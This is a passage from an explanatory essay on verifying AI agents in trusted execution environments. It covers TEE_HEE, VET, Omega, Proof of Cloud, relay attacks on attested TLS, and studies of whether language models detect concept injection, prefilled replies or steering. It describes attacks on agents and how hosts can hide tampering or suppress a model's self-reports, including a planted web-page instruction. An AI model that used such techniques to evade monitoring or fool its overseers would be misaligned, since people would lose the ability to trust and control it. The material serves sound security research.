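Removing or reordering entries changes the result. TEE_HEE's last register had three entries, for the file system, the application and a certificate. An observer could hash them in order and compare the result with the quote. The application's entry was the hash of a settings file that specified the exact program to run.

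The settings file also contained API keys (passwords for outside services), so the developers couldn't publish it. Instead, they used a zero-knowledge proof, which proves something about data without revealing the data. It proved that the file had the hash in the log and that one line in it named the published program. The proof didn't cover the other lines. In principle, one of them could have pointed the agent to a different server for its language model, or started a second program alongside it.

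Observers also couldn't yet rebuild an identical copy of the operating system's image from its source code, though they could download and inspect the image. According to Phala, the first three registers cover the kernel and its initial file system, but two of the three were all zeros, the value of an empty log. As with any measurement, a match would not show that the code was good.

### What stayed outside the guarantee

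The virtual machine held the agent's memory database and the program that ran the agent, but not the language model. Nous Research was open about this omission, the biggest one. The agent sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' models, and the team explicitly trusted OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter or at the company running the model could have written any of the posts without changing the attestation quote.

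The team could also stop the agent by unplugging the one machine that ran it. After seven days, the program was to print the account's credentials in a log so that a human could recover the account or pass it to another AI. Anyone who read the code could have learned this. But because a quote has no expiry date, someone who checked the original quote on the eighth day would get the same result as on the first, even though a human might have the password by then.

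Either X or Cock.li could presumably have locked the agent out, and X could have let someone else in. Nous Research acknowledged that X wasn't built for such agents and hoped that platforms would eventually run part of their login systems in TEEs.

### "Free from human meddling"

Nous Research wrote that exclusive ownership of accounts lets agents prove they are "free from human meddling". Phala went further and wrote that even hackers with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with the agent.

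TEE.fail disproved Phala's claim a year later. Chuang and colleagues used forged quotes to break the guarantees of all applications that rely on dstack. The attack requires fitting an interposer to a server, which anyone who can unplug the server can usually do. TEE_HEE's developers could have used it before the launch to extract the certifying key from a server of their own. They could then have run the published program on an ordinary virtual machine, read the new password from its memory, and signed a quote containing the username. Every check that Phala describes would have passed.

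Researchers have also found software flaws that an operator could have exploited. The migration flaw that Swidowski and colleagues found exposed the memory of any TDX machine that allowed migration. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes a flaw in eight confidential computing systems. The host supplies a disk whose header specifies an encryption method that does nothing, so the virtual machine writes its secrets to the disk unencrypted. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59054* lists dstack among the affected systems, with a fix in version 0.5.4.

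There is no evidence that anyone used these attacks on TEE_HEE, or that the disk flaw affected it. The team very probably did what it described. But within 34 minutes of the announcement, a stranger had created a cryptocurrency token called $TEE, whose nominal value soon reached $45 million. A friendly post from the agent might have moved the price, so somebody had a motive to cheat. Nous Research denied any link with a token. Phala argued that the attestation data made this denial easy to verify, but a quote can show only that the agent's code doesn't create or control tokens, not who bought them.

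Like the bank's agent, TEE_HEE had no way to check any of this for itself. Its code would have changed the same passwords and posted on the same schedule in an emulator, and only its followers could do the checking. The language model was even further from the evidence. It received text over the network, and anyone who controlled that text could have told it that its quote was valid. (Whether a model can judge from its own workings that someone has tampered with it is a separate question.)

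### VET: proofs from a host that nobody trusts

Interest in such agents has grown since. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems that can acquire, manage and spend resources are a new class of AI with distinct governance problems. Outsiders who deal with such an agent will want to know whether its decisions are its own. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers posed as their own agents for financial gain, or allegedly altered an agent's output to advertise tokens.

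VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) assumes that the host is fully malicious and can swap the model, change the inputs, and invent or hide outputs. It also assumes that the host can't break standard cryptography and that the outside services the agent uses, such as a language model's API, behave correctly. Roughly, VET trusts the model's provider, as TEE_HEE does, but doesn't trust the machine.

An agent in VET consists of a language model and a set of tools. Its agent identity document lists each of these and how to check it. In one example, the entry for the model contains the name GPT-4o, the web address that serves it, hashes of the code that prepares requests and reads replies, and the public key of the party that vouches for the exchange. The hash of the whole document is the agent's ID, so a host that substitutes a cheaper model can't keep the old ID and still produce valid proofs.

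For each output, the host supplies a trace of the steps that led to it and a proof for each step. The verifier checks all the proofs and whether the steps fit together. If a trace has *n* proofs and the chance of forging any one of them is at most *ε*, the chance of forging the trace is at most *n* · *ε*. With 100 proofs and a one-in-a-billion chance for each, that is at most one in 10 million.

Different steps can use different kinds of proof:

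- A TEE can run a tool or an open model itself and attest to the code, for at most about 30% more time.
- A TEE proxy passes messages between the agent and an outside service and signs what it saw. It adds little delay, but the proxy sees everything unencrypted.
- A purely cryptographic proof needs no trusted machine. It takes roughly 100 to 10,000 times as long as the computation, and proofs for a tiny network with 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds per output.
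- Several operators can repeat a computation and compare results.
- A Web Proof shows what a website sent over an ordinary encrypted connection.

Web Proofs are the most useful of these for an agent whose model belongs to another company. Normally, a recording of an encrypted web session proves nothing to anyone else, because both ends have the same session keys and the customer could have made up the server's half. In a Web Proof, a third party called a notary holds part of the customer's keys, so neither the customer nor the notary can complete the session alone. The notary never sees the readable text, but at the end it signs a commitment to the encrypted conversation. The customer can then reveal the model's answer while keeping its API key hidden. The company running the model doesn't have to change anything.

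Grigor and colleagues timed this with a short prompt and reply. The figures are average seconds per message.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
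| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

On the first message, every model took less than 3 times as long through the notary as in a direct call, which matches the overhead they describe as typical. By the 32nd message, four of the five models exceeded that ratio, and the smallest took nearly 8 times as long as a direct call. The overhead grows because the agent resends the entire conversation each time, giving the notary more to process. The ratios may be a little too high because the direct calls were timed only at the start of a conversation. Summarizing old messages would help. A few seconds hardly matter to an agent that makes one investment decision an hour, though they would annoy someone chatting with it.

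### What the host can still do

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to test the system. It gets prices and market sentiment through a TEE proxy, queries Claude Haiku 4.5 for a trading decision, uses a Web Proof to show that the answer came from the model, and trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the agent used a TEE proxy instead of a Web Proof for the model.

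The combination can be trusted only if each of its proofs can. VeriTrade's proxy runs on Intel TDX, so a host that could forge TDX attestation quotes could report false prices with a valid signature. The Web Proof would still correctly show what the model recommended, but the recommendation would be based on false prices. A dishonest notary could do more damage by signing conversations that never took place. Running the notary in a TEE made a 32-message session about 12% slower. Splitting the notary's job among several organizations would reduce the dependence on any one of them.

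A host can also cheat without forging anything. It can withhold an output, delay it until the price has moved, or present an old one as new, since the proofs don't yet guarantee freshness. Choosing among outputs may be the most tempting option, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose the model recommends buying in 30% of runs, and the host wants it to buy. If the host asks five times and publishes only a favorable answer, the chance of getting at least one is

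1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

and that answer comes with a perfectly genuine proof. Grigor and colleagues accept this limit. They claim to authenticate individual outputs, and describe independence from the host's influence as a goal they have not reached.

VET also doesn't keep the agent's secrets from the host, which holds the API keys and the prompts. A Web Proof keeps data private only from the notary and the verifier. A host with the password to a Twitter account can post anything, so VET can't give an agent sole ownership of the account, which TEE_HEE's design was meant to do. Followers would have to ignore any post without a proof.

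### Putting the model inside as well

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built on the opposite assumption, that the hardware can be trusted. Omega puts as much as possible inside that hardware, which consists of AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The language model runs on the protected GPU, so Omega doesn't depend on OpenRouter as TEE_HEE does. Prompts reach the model through an encrypted channel.

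Many agents share one confidential virtual machine. A small monitor has the highest privileges, the software that manages the agents comes next, and the agents have the lowest. That software checks every message an agent sends to a tool or another agent against rules the agent can't change. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to buy guitars only in pairs, but a rule that allows one purchase will block the second. Each action goes into a log in which any later change can be detected.

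Attesting everything from scratch took about 25 seconds (8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent). Omega therefore measures these three once and reuses the results, so each request needs only about 0.2 seconds to check the new input and output. Each agent turn took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs.

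Those tests used a prototype without the barriers between privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement that the barriers would slow the system by at most 0.03%. That estimate is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the barriers would work. They also verified the attestation protocol with a theorem-proving tool, assuming that the processor's own reports are sound.

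Omega therefore relies on the processor working correctly, and its threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. The test server used AMD EPYC 9654 processors, from a series that needed a fix for Fabricked the same month the paper came out. Omega's rules and logs would not have stopped an operator who used that flaw.

Side channels are a particular problem for a model inside a TEE. *OTRO* (2026) describes an attack called TDXRay, which recovered users' prompts from a model in a TDX virtual machine while its memory stayed encrypted. A model's tokenizer splits text into short pieces and looks each one up in a table. The attacker first sends their own prompts to learn where each piece sits in memory. They then watch which parts of the table the tokenizer reads for a victim's prompt, and reconstruct the text with more than 90% similarity. AMD's *TDXRay*, a notice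 about the same research, says the techniques involve known behavior outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Moving the model into a TEE probably still improves privacy, since a company that serves requests through an ordinary API can read the prompts directly.

VET requires less trust in the machine than Omega does, and it suits a public trading record, where only the API key is secret. An agent that reads medical files needs something like Omega, because proving afterward that the agent's answer was genuine doesn't keep the files private.

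### Five operators

In all three designs, one operator can switch the agent off. Giving the same work to several operators solves that. It also makes wrong results easier to catch but secrets easier to leak, just as using several chip makers does. Suppose there are five independent operators, each with a 10% chance of being dishonest, and the dishonest ones cooperate.

| Arrangement | It fails if | Probability |
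|---|---|---|
| One operator does the work | that operator is dishonest | 10% |
| Five do it, and any disagreement raises an alarm | all five are dishonest | 0.1⁵ = 0.001% |
| Five do it, and the majority's answer counts | at least three are dishonest | about 0.86% |
| Each of the five holds the whole password | any one is dishonest | 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% |
| The password is split so that any three pieces are enough | at least three are dishonest | about 0.86% |

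One honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result, which brings the risk down from 10% to one in 100,000. But if every disagreement stops the work, a single dishonest operator can stop it by lying, and there is a 41% chance that at least one is dishonest. Taking a majority vote avoids this at the price of a larger risk of error. The figure of 0.86% is the chance of exactly three, four or five dishonest operators:

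10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Comparing answers works only if honest operators all get the same answer. Grigor and colleagues note that this is hard for agents, because a model's words are often sampled at random and prices change from one second to the next. The operators could agree on the random numbers and use the same recorded prices, but then everyone has to trust whoever recorded the prices. Running a large model five times also costs about five times as much as running it once.

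Running five copies of TEE_HEE would make it very hard to switch off, but each copy would need the password. *Dstack*, a post on Flashbots' forum, describes how a new machine gets a copy of such a secret. The new machine presents a quote to a machine that already has the secret, which checks the quote and sends the secret back. Somebody with a forged quote would need to fool only one of the machines holding the secret to get it. The Secret network's shared master key had the same weakness.

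Splitting the password brings the risk back down to 0.86% and lets the group keep operating without two of its members. As with a key split between chip makers, the operators have to work on the pieces separately. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, this increases delay and network traffic, especially when the operators are far apart.

The calculations also assume that the operators fail independently. The same essay describes a network that anyone may join but whose machines are all TDX virtual machines in Google's US data centers. Five such machines have different administrators but share the same cloud company, chip maker and government. If a shared weakness has a 2% chance of compromising all five at once, the chance that they all give the same wrong answer is at least 2%, or 2,000 times the figure in the table.

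## Language models asked whether they have been tampered with

A language model has even less evidence about its situation than an ordinary program, because nearly all of that evidence arrives as text. The model processes text in short pieces called tokens, passing lists of numbers called activations through a series of layers to produce the next token. The result depends on the text, the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training), and usually a random choice among likely tokens. Nothing from an earlier conversation is available to the model unless a program puts it back into the text.

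A host can interfere with any of these:

- **The text.** The host can edit the user's messages, the results of tools, or notes the model saved earlier.
- **The model's own replies.** The agent's software usually sends the whole conversation back at every turn, so a host can insert a reply that the model never wrote, or write the start of its next one. Researchers call this prefilling.
- **The weights.** The host can train the model further or swap in a different one.
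- **The activations.** The host can add numbers to a layer while the model runs, which pushes it toward a topic or an attitude. Researchers call this steering.

Whoever runs the agent's program can edit the text sent to the model and the model's replies. Changing weights or activations requires control of the computer that runs the model, and in TEE_HEE's case that computer belonged to another company.

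### Notes that the user could edit

Suppose a user's assistant saves observations after each conversation and reads them before the next. The files are on the user's own computer, and the user wants to show the model that nobody has altered them.

A digital signature could reveal changes to the notes if a separate program in a TEE kept the signing key and signed them. The user can't hold the key, because they could sign altered notes. The model can't hold it either, because the host can read anything in the model's text, and the model retains nothing outside that text.

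Requiring signatures from several people makes forgery harder, much as splitting a password among several operators makes theft harder. The signers are less likely to conspire if they differ in language, religion and politics. Other AI systems could hold some of the keys.

None of this helps the model check the signatures, because it depends on the host for both the public keys and the checking tool, just as the copy of the bank's agent in an emulator does. The host can make the tool return "valid" for a false note.

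### Proof of work

Proof of work needs no keys, but it assumes that the user doesn't have an enormous amount of computing power. The user adds a number to the end of a message, hashes the two together, and tries other numbers until the hash starts with *k* zero bits. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^*k*. Finding a number that works therefore takes about 2^*k* hashes on average, while checking it takes one.

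With *k* = 40, that is about 1.1 trillion attempts, or 18 minutes for a computer that makes a billion a second. With *k* = 80, the same computer would need about 38 million years. Anyone who changes the message has to start the search again. But the hash shows only that somebody did the search, not whether the message is true, because a false message takes as much work as a true one.

The Bitcoin blockchain uses proof of work to timestamp data. Each block of transactions contains the hash of the block before it and needs its own proof of work. If a user puts the hash of some notes into block *N*, a forger must redo the work for block *N* and every block since to replace that hash. The model would only need to know that faking so much work would exceed any plausible attacker's budget, even if it didn't know that this was the real Bitcoin chain.

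A timestamp would be good evidence that the notes existed by a certain date, but it wouldn't show that they were the only version. A dishonest user could timestamp two versions on the same day and later show the model whichever one suited them.

A host can also reuse an old proof. Bitcoin's proofs of work are public, so anyone can copy them without doing the work. To get a fresh proof, the model could choose a random number and ask for a valid hash of data that includes it. But the host can pause the model, unnoticed, while it searches for that hash. It can also repeat the random choices from an earlier run, so that the model picks the same number and the old proof is still valid.

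The model would also have to check the proof of work. SHA-256, the hash that Bitcoin uses, puts every 64 bytes through 64 rounds of arithmetic. This is probably too much for one pass through a model's layers, so the model would have to write down intermediate results and read them back from text that the host can edit. If it uses a tool instead, the host can falsify the answer. Proof of work therefore helps only a model that can check the hash without relying on anything the host controls, which today's models can't do.

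### Planting a concept

A model might still detect interference from its effects on the model's own activations. Anthropic published experiments on this in October 2025 and announced them in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). The method, which Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes in detail, goes like this:

1. Record the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for similar requests about other words. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
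2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the bread vector at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it has written the word, and then names the right concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. The model usually didn't report weak injections, and very strong ones garbled its output. In one trial with the "ocean" vector, the model denied detecting anything but still mentioned the ocean.

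Suppose an owner puts the chance of such an injection at 10% and asks the model. If it answers "no", Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1.00) ≈ 8.2%

so the denial is worth very little. A "yes" means much more, but how much depends on the rate of false alarms. A hundred trials without one are still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and at that rate a "yes" would raise the chance of an injection only to 43%.

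A real host also wouldn't announce its tampering. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the injected concept.

### Something unusual

Several groups have repeated the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

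Some of those reports reflected only a tendency to answer "yes". At many layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this didn't happen, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported its own injection more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that part of the effect is real. In a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the tendency to answer "yes" seems to explain the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections pushed it toward "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater.

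*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the most damaging criticism of using such reports to detect a dishonest host. In Lindsey's design, the model's activations are unusual on exactly the trials where a researcher has altered them, so a model can score perfectly by detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept, with its activations left unaltered. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Such a model would report tampering as readily after an unusual prompt from a user as after interference by a hostile operator.

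The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first turn of a conversation, and removed it before asking the model whether it had detected an injection. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. After the model had read a document explaining how it might detect an injection, the probability was 39.9% with one and 0.8% without. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. Qwen did about equally well when the prompt falsely claimed that researchers had changed its weights, so its "yes" doesn't show which kind of tampering took place.

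### Words the model never wrote

Lindsey also planted the word "bread" in Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. But when the researchers also injected a vector representing "bread" into its activations *before* the planted word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector afterward had no such effect. The model apparently judged whether it had meant the word by checking earlier activations that represented what it was about to say, which the injection had changed.

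Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used less obvious insertions. They found everyday questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent or blockbuster video games, and inserted text in which the model appeared to argue for the opposite preference. When asked whether the words were its own, Claude Opus 4.5 said no for 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and for none of its genuine replies. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions in its written reasoning.

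A careful host could make this detection much harder. Models detected planted text largely by its style, and they did so less often when the text imitated their own answers. In one test, Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had inserted by mistake. When simply asked to continue a doctored conversation, models almost never objected, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes did.

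Open models sometimes accept planted text as their own even when it is harmful. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, planted the opening words of replies that ten models would normally have refused to give, and let the models continue. Asked afterward, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the resulting replies. Asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not text had been planted. The models that did disown a reply mostly cited safety rules, which suggests that they were judging the content and had no separate record of who wrote it. If so, they would have little reason to disown a harmless lie planted by a host.

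### Training a model to notice

Training improves detection. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models on examples with and without injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts that weren't in its training, up from 7.9% before training, and gave no false alarms.

The trained models, however, recognized a particular kind of change. Rivera and Africa made vectors of the same size by ten other methods and tried them on Gemma 2 9B. The model detected about 90% or more of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% of those from principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main patterns in data. Detection also depended on strength, falling from 94% at strength 2 to 56% at strength 1 and zero at strength 0.5.

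An operator who has the weights can exploit these gaps by testing changes on a private copy. If the model misses 4.5% of changes and the misses are independent, the operator will need about 22 tries on average to find a change it misses, and can then make that change to the real agent.

Detecting steering didn't help the models resist it, either. When Rivera and Africa steered Gemma toward wrong answers to factual questions, the version trained to detect steering gave the wrong answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original. Training also raised Qwen's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering.

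### Changing the answer

A host that can alter a model's activations can also alter the model's reports about them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) showed this in Gemma 3 27B while studying how such reports arise. It traced them to "gate" features, patterns of activity that push the model toward answering "no". An injected concept normally suppresses these features, which allows a "yes". When the researchers restored the features to their usual values but left the concept in place, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model could still name the concept 46.2% of the time when forced to guess, down from 57.7%, so most of the information remained even though the model reported it much less often.

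Zou, Sun and colleagues got a similar result from a stricter test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked the model to name the place or say there was none. Three open models picked the right place 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten, so the models do have some access to the change. But resetting 32 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), at most 4.2% of the total, often made the models answer "none". Redirecting one or two other heads made them name a different place.

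A model can also wrongly report tampering. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that adding a "yes" direction to the activations of image-reading models produced more reports of injected thoughts under one prompt, but didn't make the models better at naming those thoughts. In separate work, a permanent adjustment to Gemma 3 27B raised *correct* detection by 75 percentage points, and a host could presumably train one that makes a model always answer "no".

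These experiments are evidence that some models sometimes detect a crude change, especially when told to look for one. Newer models may well do better. But the researchers were not trying to hide their changes, and a host that was could make smaller ones, test them beforehand and suppress the model's report. The host could also copy the conversation and the activations without changing anything, which would leave the model, like any other program, with nothing to detect.

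To check whether a host has altered a model's weights, an owner would do better to compare hashes than to ask the model. A TEE can hash the weights as they load, as Omega does, and the owner can compare the hash in the attestation quote with the published one. This check is only as reliable as the quote, but it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

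## Proof of Cloud: showing where the hardware is

A quote doesn't show where the processor is or who has physical access to it. A server in a guarded data center and one in somebody's garage, with an interposer on its memory bus, can produce equally valid quotes. Since the memory-bus attacks of 2025, researchers and companies have been working on ways to show that the hardware that produced a quote belongs to a named data center operator. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* calls such evidence Proof of Cloud.

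### The right quote from the wrong machine

Customers usually reach an online service over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The server presents a certificate showing whose server it is. Attested TLS adds a quote showing what code the server runs.

Some versions send the quote *instead of* the certificate, so the customer learns what the code is but not whose server is running it. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that this exposed Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard to diversion attacks. Suppose the approved version of the bank's agent is running both in the cloud and in a garage. Someone who controls part of the network can connect the bank to the garage. The garage server's quote is genuine and describes the right code, so the bank accepts it.

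A relay attack presents one machine's quote over a connection to another. The simplest kind works when the quote contains only the bank's random number:

1. The bank tries to connect to its agent, reaches the attacker's computer, and sends it a random number.
2. The attacker connects to the real agent and passes the number on.
3. The real agent returns a quote that contains the number.
4. The attacker forwards the quote. It passes every check, and the bank sends its secrets to the attacker.

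The procedure described earlier for the bank's payment key prevents this, because the quote also contains a public key and the attacker doesn't have the matching private key. If the private key leaks, the attack works again.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven ways of tying a quote to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Using ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, they found that none of the seven prevented relay attacks.

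| What ties the quote to the connection | Systems that use it |
|---|---|
| The customer's TLS random number | none listed |
| A separate random number for attestation | none listed |
| An "early exporter", a value derived from the connection's secrets partway through the handshake | none listed |
| The server's public key | none listed |
| Attestation number and early exporter | none listed |
| Attestation number and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's AI, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium |
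| Attestation number, early exporter and public key | a draft internet standard, since withdrawn |

Meta's entry is the Private Processing system for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, is tracked as CVE-2026-33697 and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

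To exploit this flaw, an attacker needs the short-lived private key that the server uses in the handshake. Sardar (2026) notes that the key may leak through a bug or may have been supplied by someone outside the TEE. A virtual machine restored from an old snapshot might also generate the same key twice. According to *TEE Anchor*, a well-designed system can lose the key only through a physical attack, but this leaves out bugs in the customer's own software, which are a common way to lose keys.

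Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also compare severity scores, such as 5.9 for Fabricked, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this because the vendors consider physical attacks out of scope, so TEE.fail has no score.

The fix is to attest after the handshake. TLS derives the keys for application data only after the server has sent its part of the handshake, so a quote sent earlier can't depend on them. A later quote can include a value derived from the finished connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the bank and another to the agent. These connections have different secrets, so the agent's quote won't match the bank's connection. Privasys, a confidential computing company, made this change in September 2026. That month, Sardar and colleagues considered both Contrast and Meta's system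 still vulnerable.

With this fix, the bank knows it has reached the machine that produced the quote. The machine could still be in the garage.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

One could try to locate a machine by timing its replies. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 1 millisecond shows only that the machine is at most 100 kilometers away. A machine in a garage across town from the data center would also pass this test. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) considers timing too noisy for this purpose and presents Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a protocol that uses a security chip many servers already have.

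The chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), stores signing keys, and its registers record the software that the server loads at startup, much as TDX's registers do for a virtual machine. If the cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centers, a signature from one of them is evidence of where the server is.

A TDX quote and a TPM quote can come from different computers even if they contain the same random number. An attacker could run the agent in a garage, take the TDX quote from there, and forward the TPM request to a server rented from the cloud company. Both quotes would still be genuine and fresh.

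DCEA links the two quotes. On a bare-metal server, which a single tenant rents whole and runs with its own hypervisor, it works like this:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the host's software, including the hypervisor, and records the results in the TPM.
2. A virtual TPM, which is a software version for use by virtual machines, creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the key's public half.
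3. The agent's virtual machine puts the same hash in its TDX quote.
4. The bank sends a random number and receives a TDX quote and a quote from the virtual TPM. It checks that both are fresh, that the TDX quote names the key that signed the other one, that their measurements agree, and that the certificates lead back to Intel and the cloud company.

If the attacker modifies the rented server's hypervisor to sign for the garage, the register values change and the key stops working.

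Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, in *Mind the Gap*, add time limits. The verifier sends its challenges at the same moment, so relaying one of them over a long distance makes its answer late. The limits can only be a backup, because relaying a request over 1,000 kilometers adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip, while a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds to produce a quote and sometimes much longer.

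Rezabek and colleagues also give a security proof, using a simulator as Pass and colleagues did. They define an ideal TEE that can prove it is in the cloud, then argue that nobody who controls the host's software can distinguish this ideal TEE from an ordinary one running DCEA. If the adversary forwards a request to another machine, the simulated TPM blocks use of the key, as a real one would. The proof assumes that the cloud company doesn't physically tamper with its servers, that the chip makers are honest, and that nobody can forge a hardware signature.

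The last assumption is a problem because forged quotes are a major reason for wanting Proof of Cloud. Someone with a key stolen from a server in their garage could run the bank's agent on a rented server in the real data center and ask it for both quotes. They could then keep the genuine TPM quote and replace the TDX quote with a forged one that names the same TPM key but contains their own public key. To catch this, the bank would also have to check that the processor identified in the TDX evidence belongs to the cloud company.

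DCEA is fast enough for occasional checks. On Google Cloud, the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a quote, TDX took 0.05, and comparing the measurements took 0.2, for a total of roughly 0.6 seconds. On bare metal, the physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and TDX took 1.1. With the comparison, the total is about 1.9 seconds, or 1.3 if the server produces both quotes at once.

DCEA is still a prototype. Of five providers Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google fully supported the bare-metal version. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the required registers. DCEA can also run on an ordinary rented virtual machine, but then the cloud company both operates and certifies the virtual TPM, so the evidence depends more on the company's honesty.

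### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) doesn't need a TPM. It uses an identifier that Intel already includes in the certificate that accompanies each quote. Flashbots describes the procedure:

1. The cloud company records the permanent ID of every processor it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates a Platform Instance Identity, or PIID. Intel signs a manifest linking the PIID to the server's processors.
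3. The company compares the manifest with its inventory and signs an endorsement, which states that the server with this PIID belongs to it.
4. The bank finds the PIID in Intel's certificate and looks for a matching endorsement.

This catches the thief with the stolen key, because Intel's certificate for that key contains the PIID of the server in the garage. No cloud company has endorsed that PIID, and the thief can't change it without invalidating Intel's signature.

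The verifier still has to decide whose endorsements to accept. The format's specification, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), allows the signer and the owner to be different organizations, so that a company can delegate the signing. Anyone can therefore write a well-formed endorsement stating that a server belongs to Google. The specification leaves it to verifiers to find out which signers to trust.

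A factory reset gives a server a new PIID, so if a cloud company resets a server before selling it, the buyer can't use the old endorsement for new quotes. But a reset doesn't affect keys that someone has already copied, and the format has no built-in way to withdraw a single endorsement. Intel's software makes endorsements last five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

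Suppose someone steals a server's certifying key in 2027 and the owner resets the server a month later. The thief still has the old key, Intel's certificate for it, and an endorsement that may be valid until 2031. A bank that checks only signatures and dates will accept all three. To stop this, the owner can ask Intel to revoke the old certificate. The owner can also revoke the certificate of the key that signed the endorsement, but doing so cancels every other endorsement signed with that key.

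Unlike DCEA, POE doesn't check the hypervisor. An operator could modify an endorsed server's hypervisor for single-stepping, and the endorsement would still be valid. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using POE to identify the server and DCEA to check the software beneath the virtual machine.

In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announces the first version of Intel's tool for extracting PIIDs from quotes and certificates. *TEE Anchor* reports that POE now ships with Intel's attestation software. No large cloud company appears to be issuing endorsements yet.

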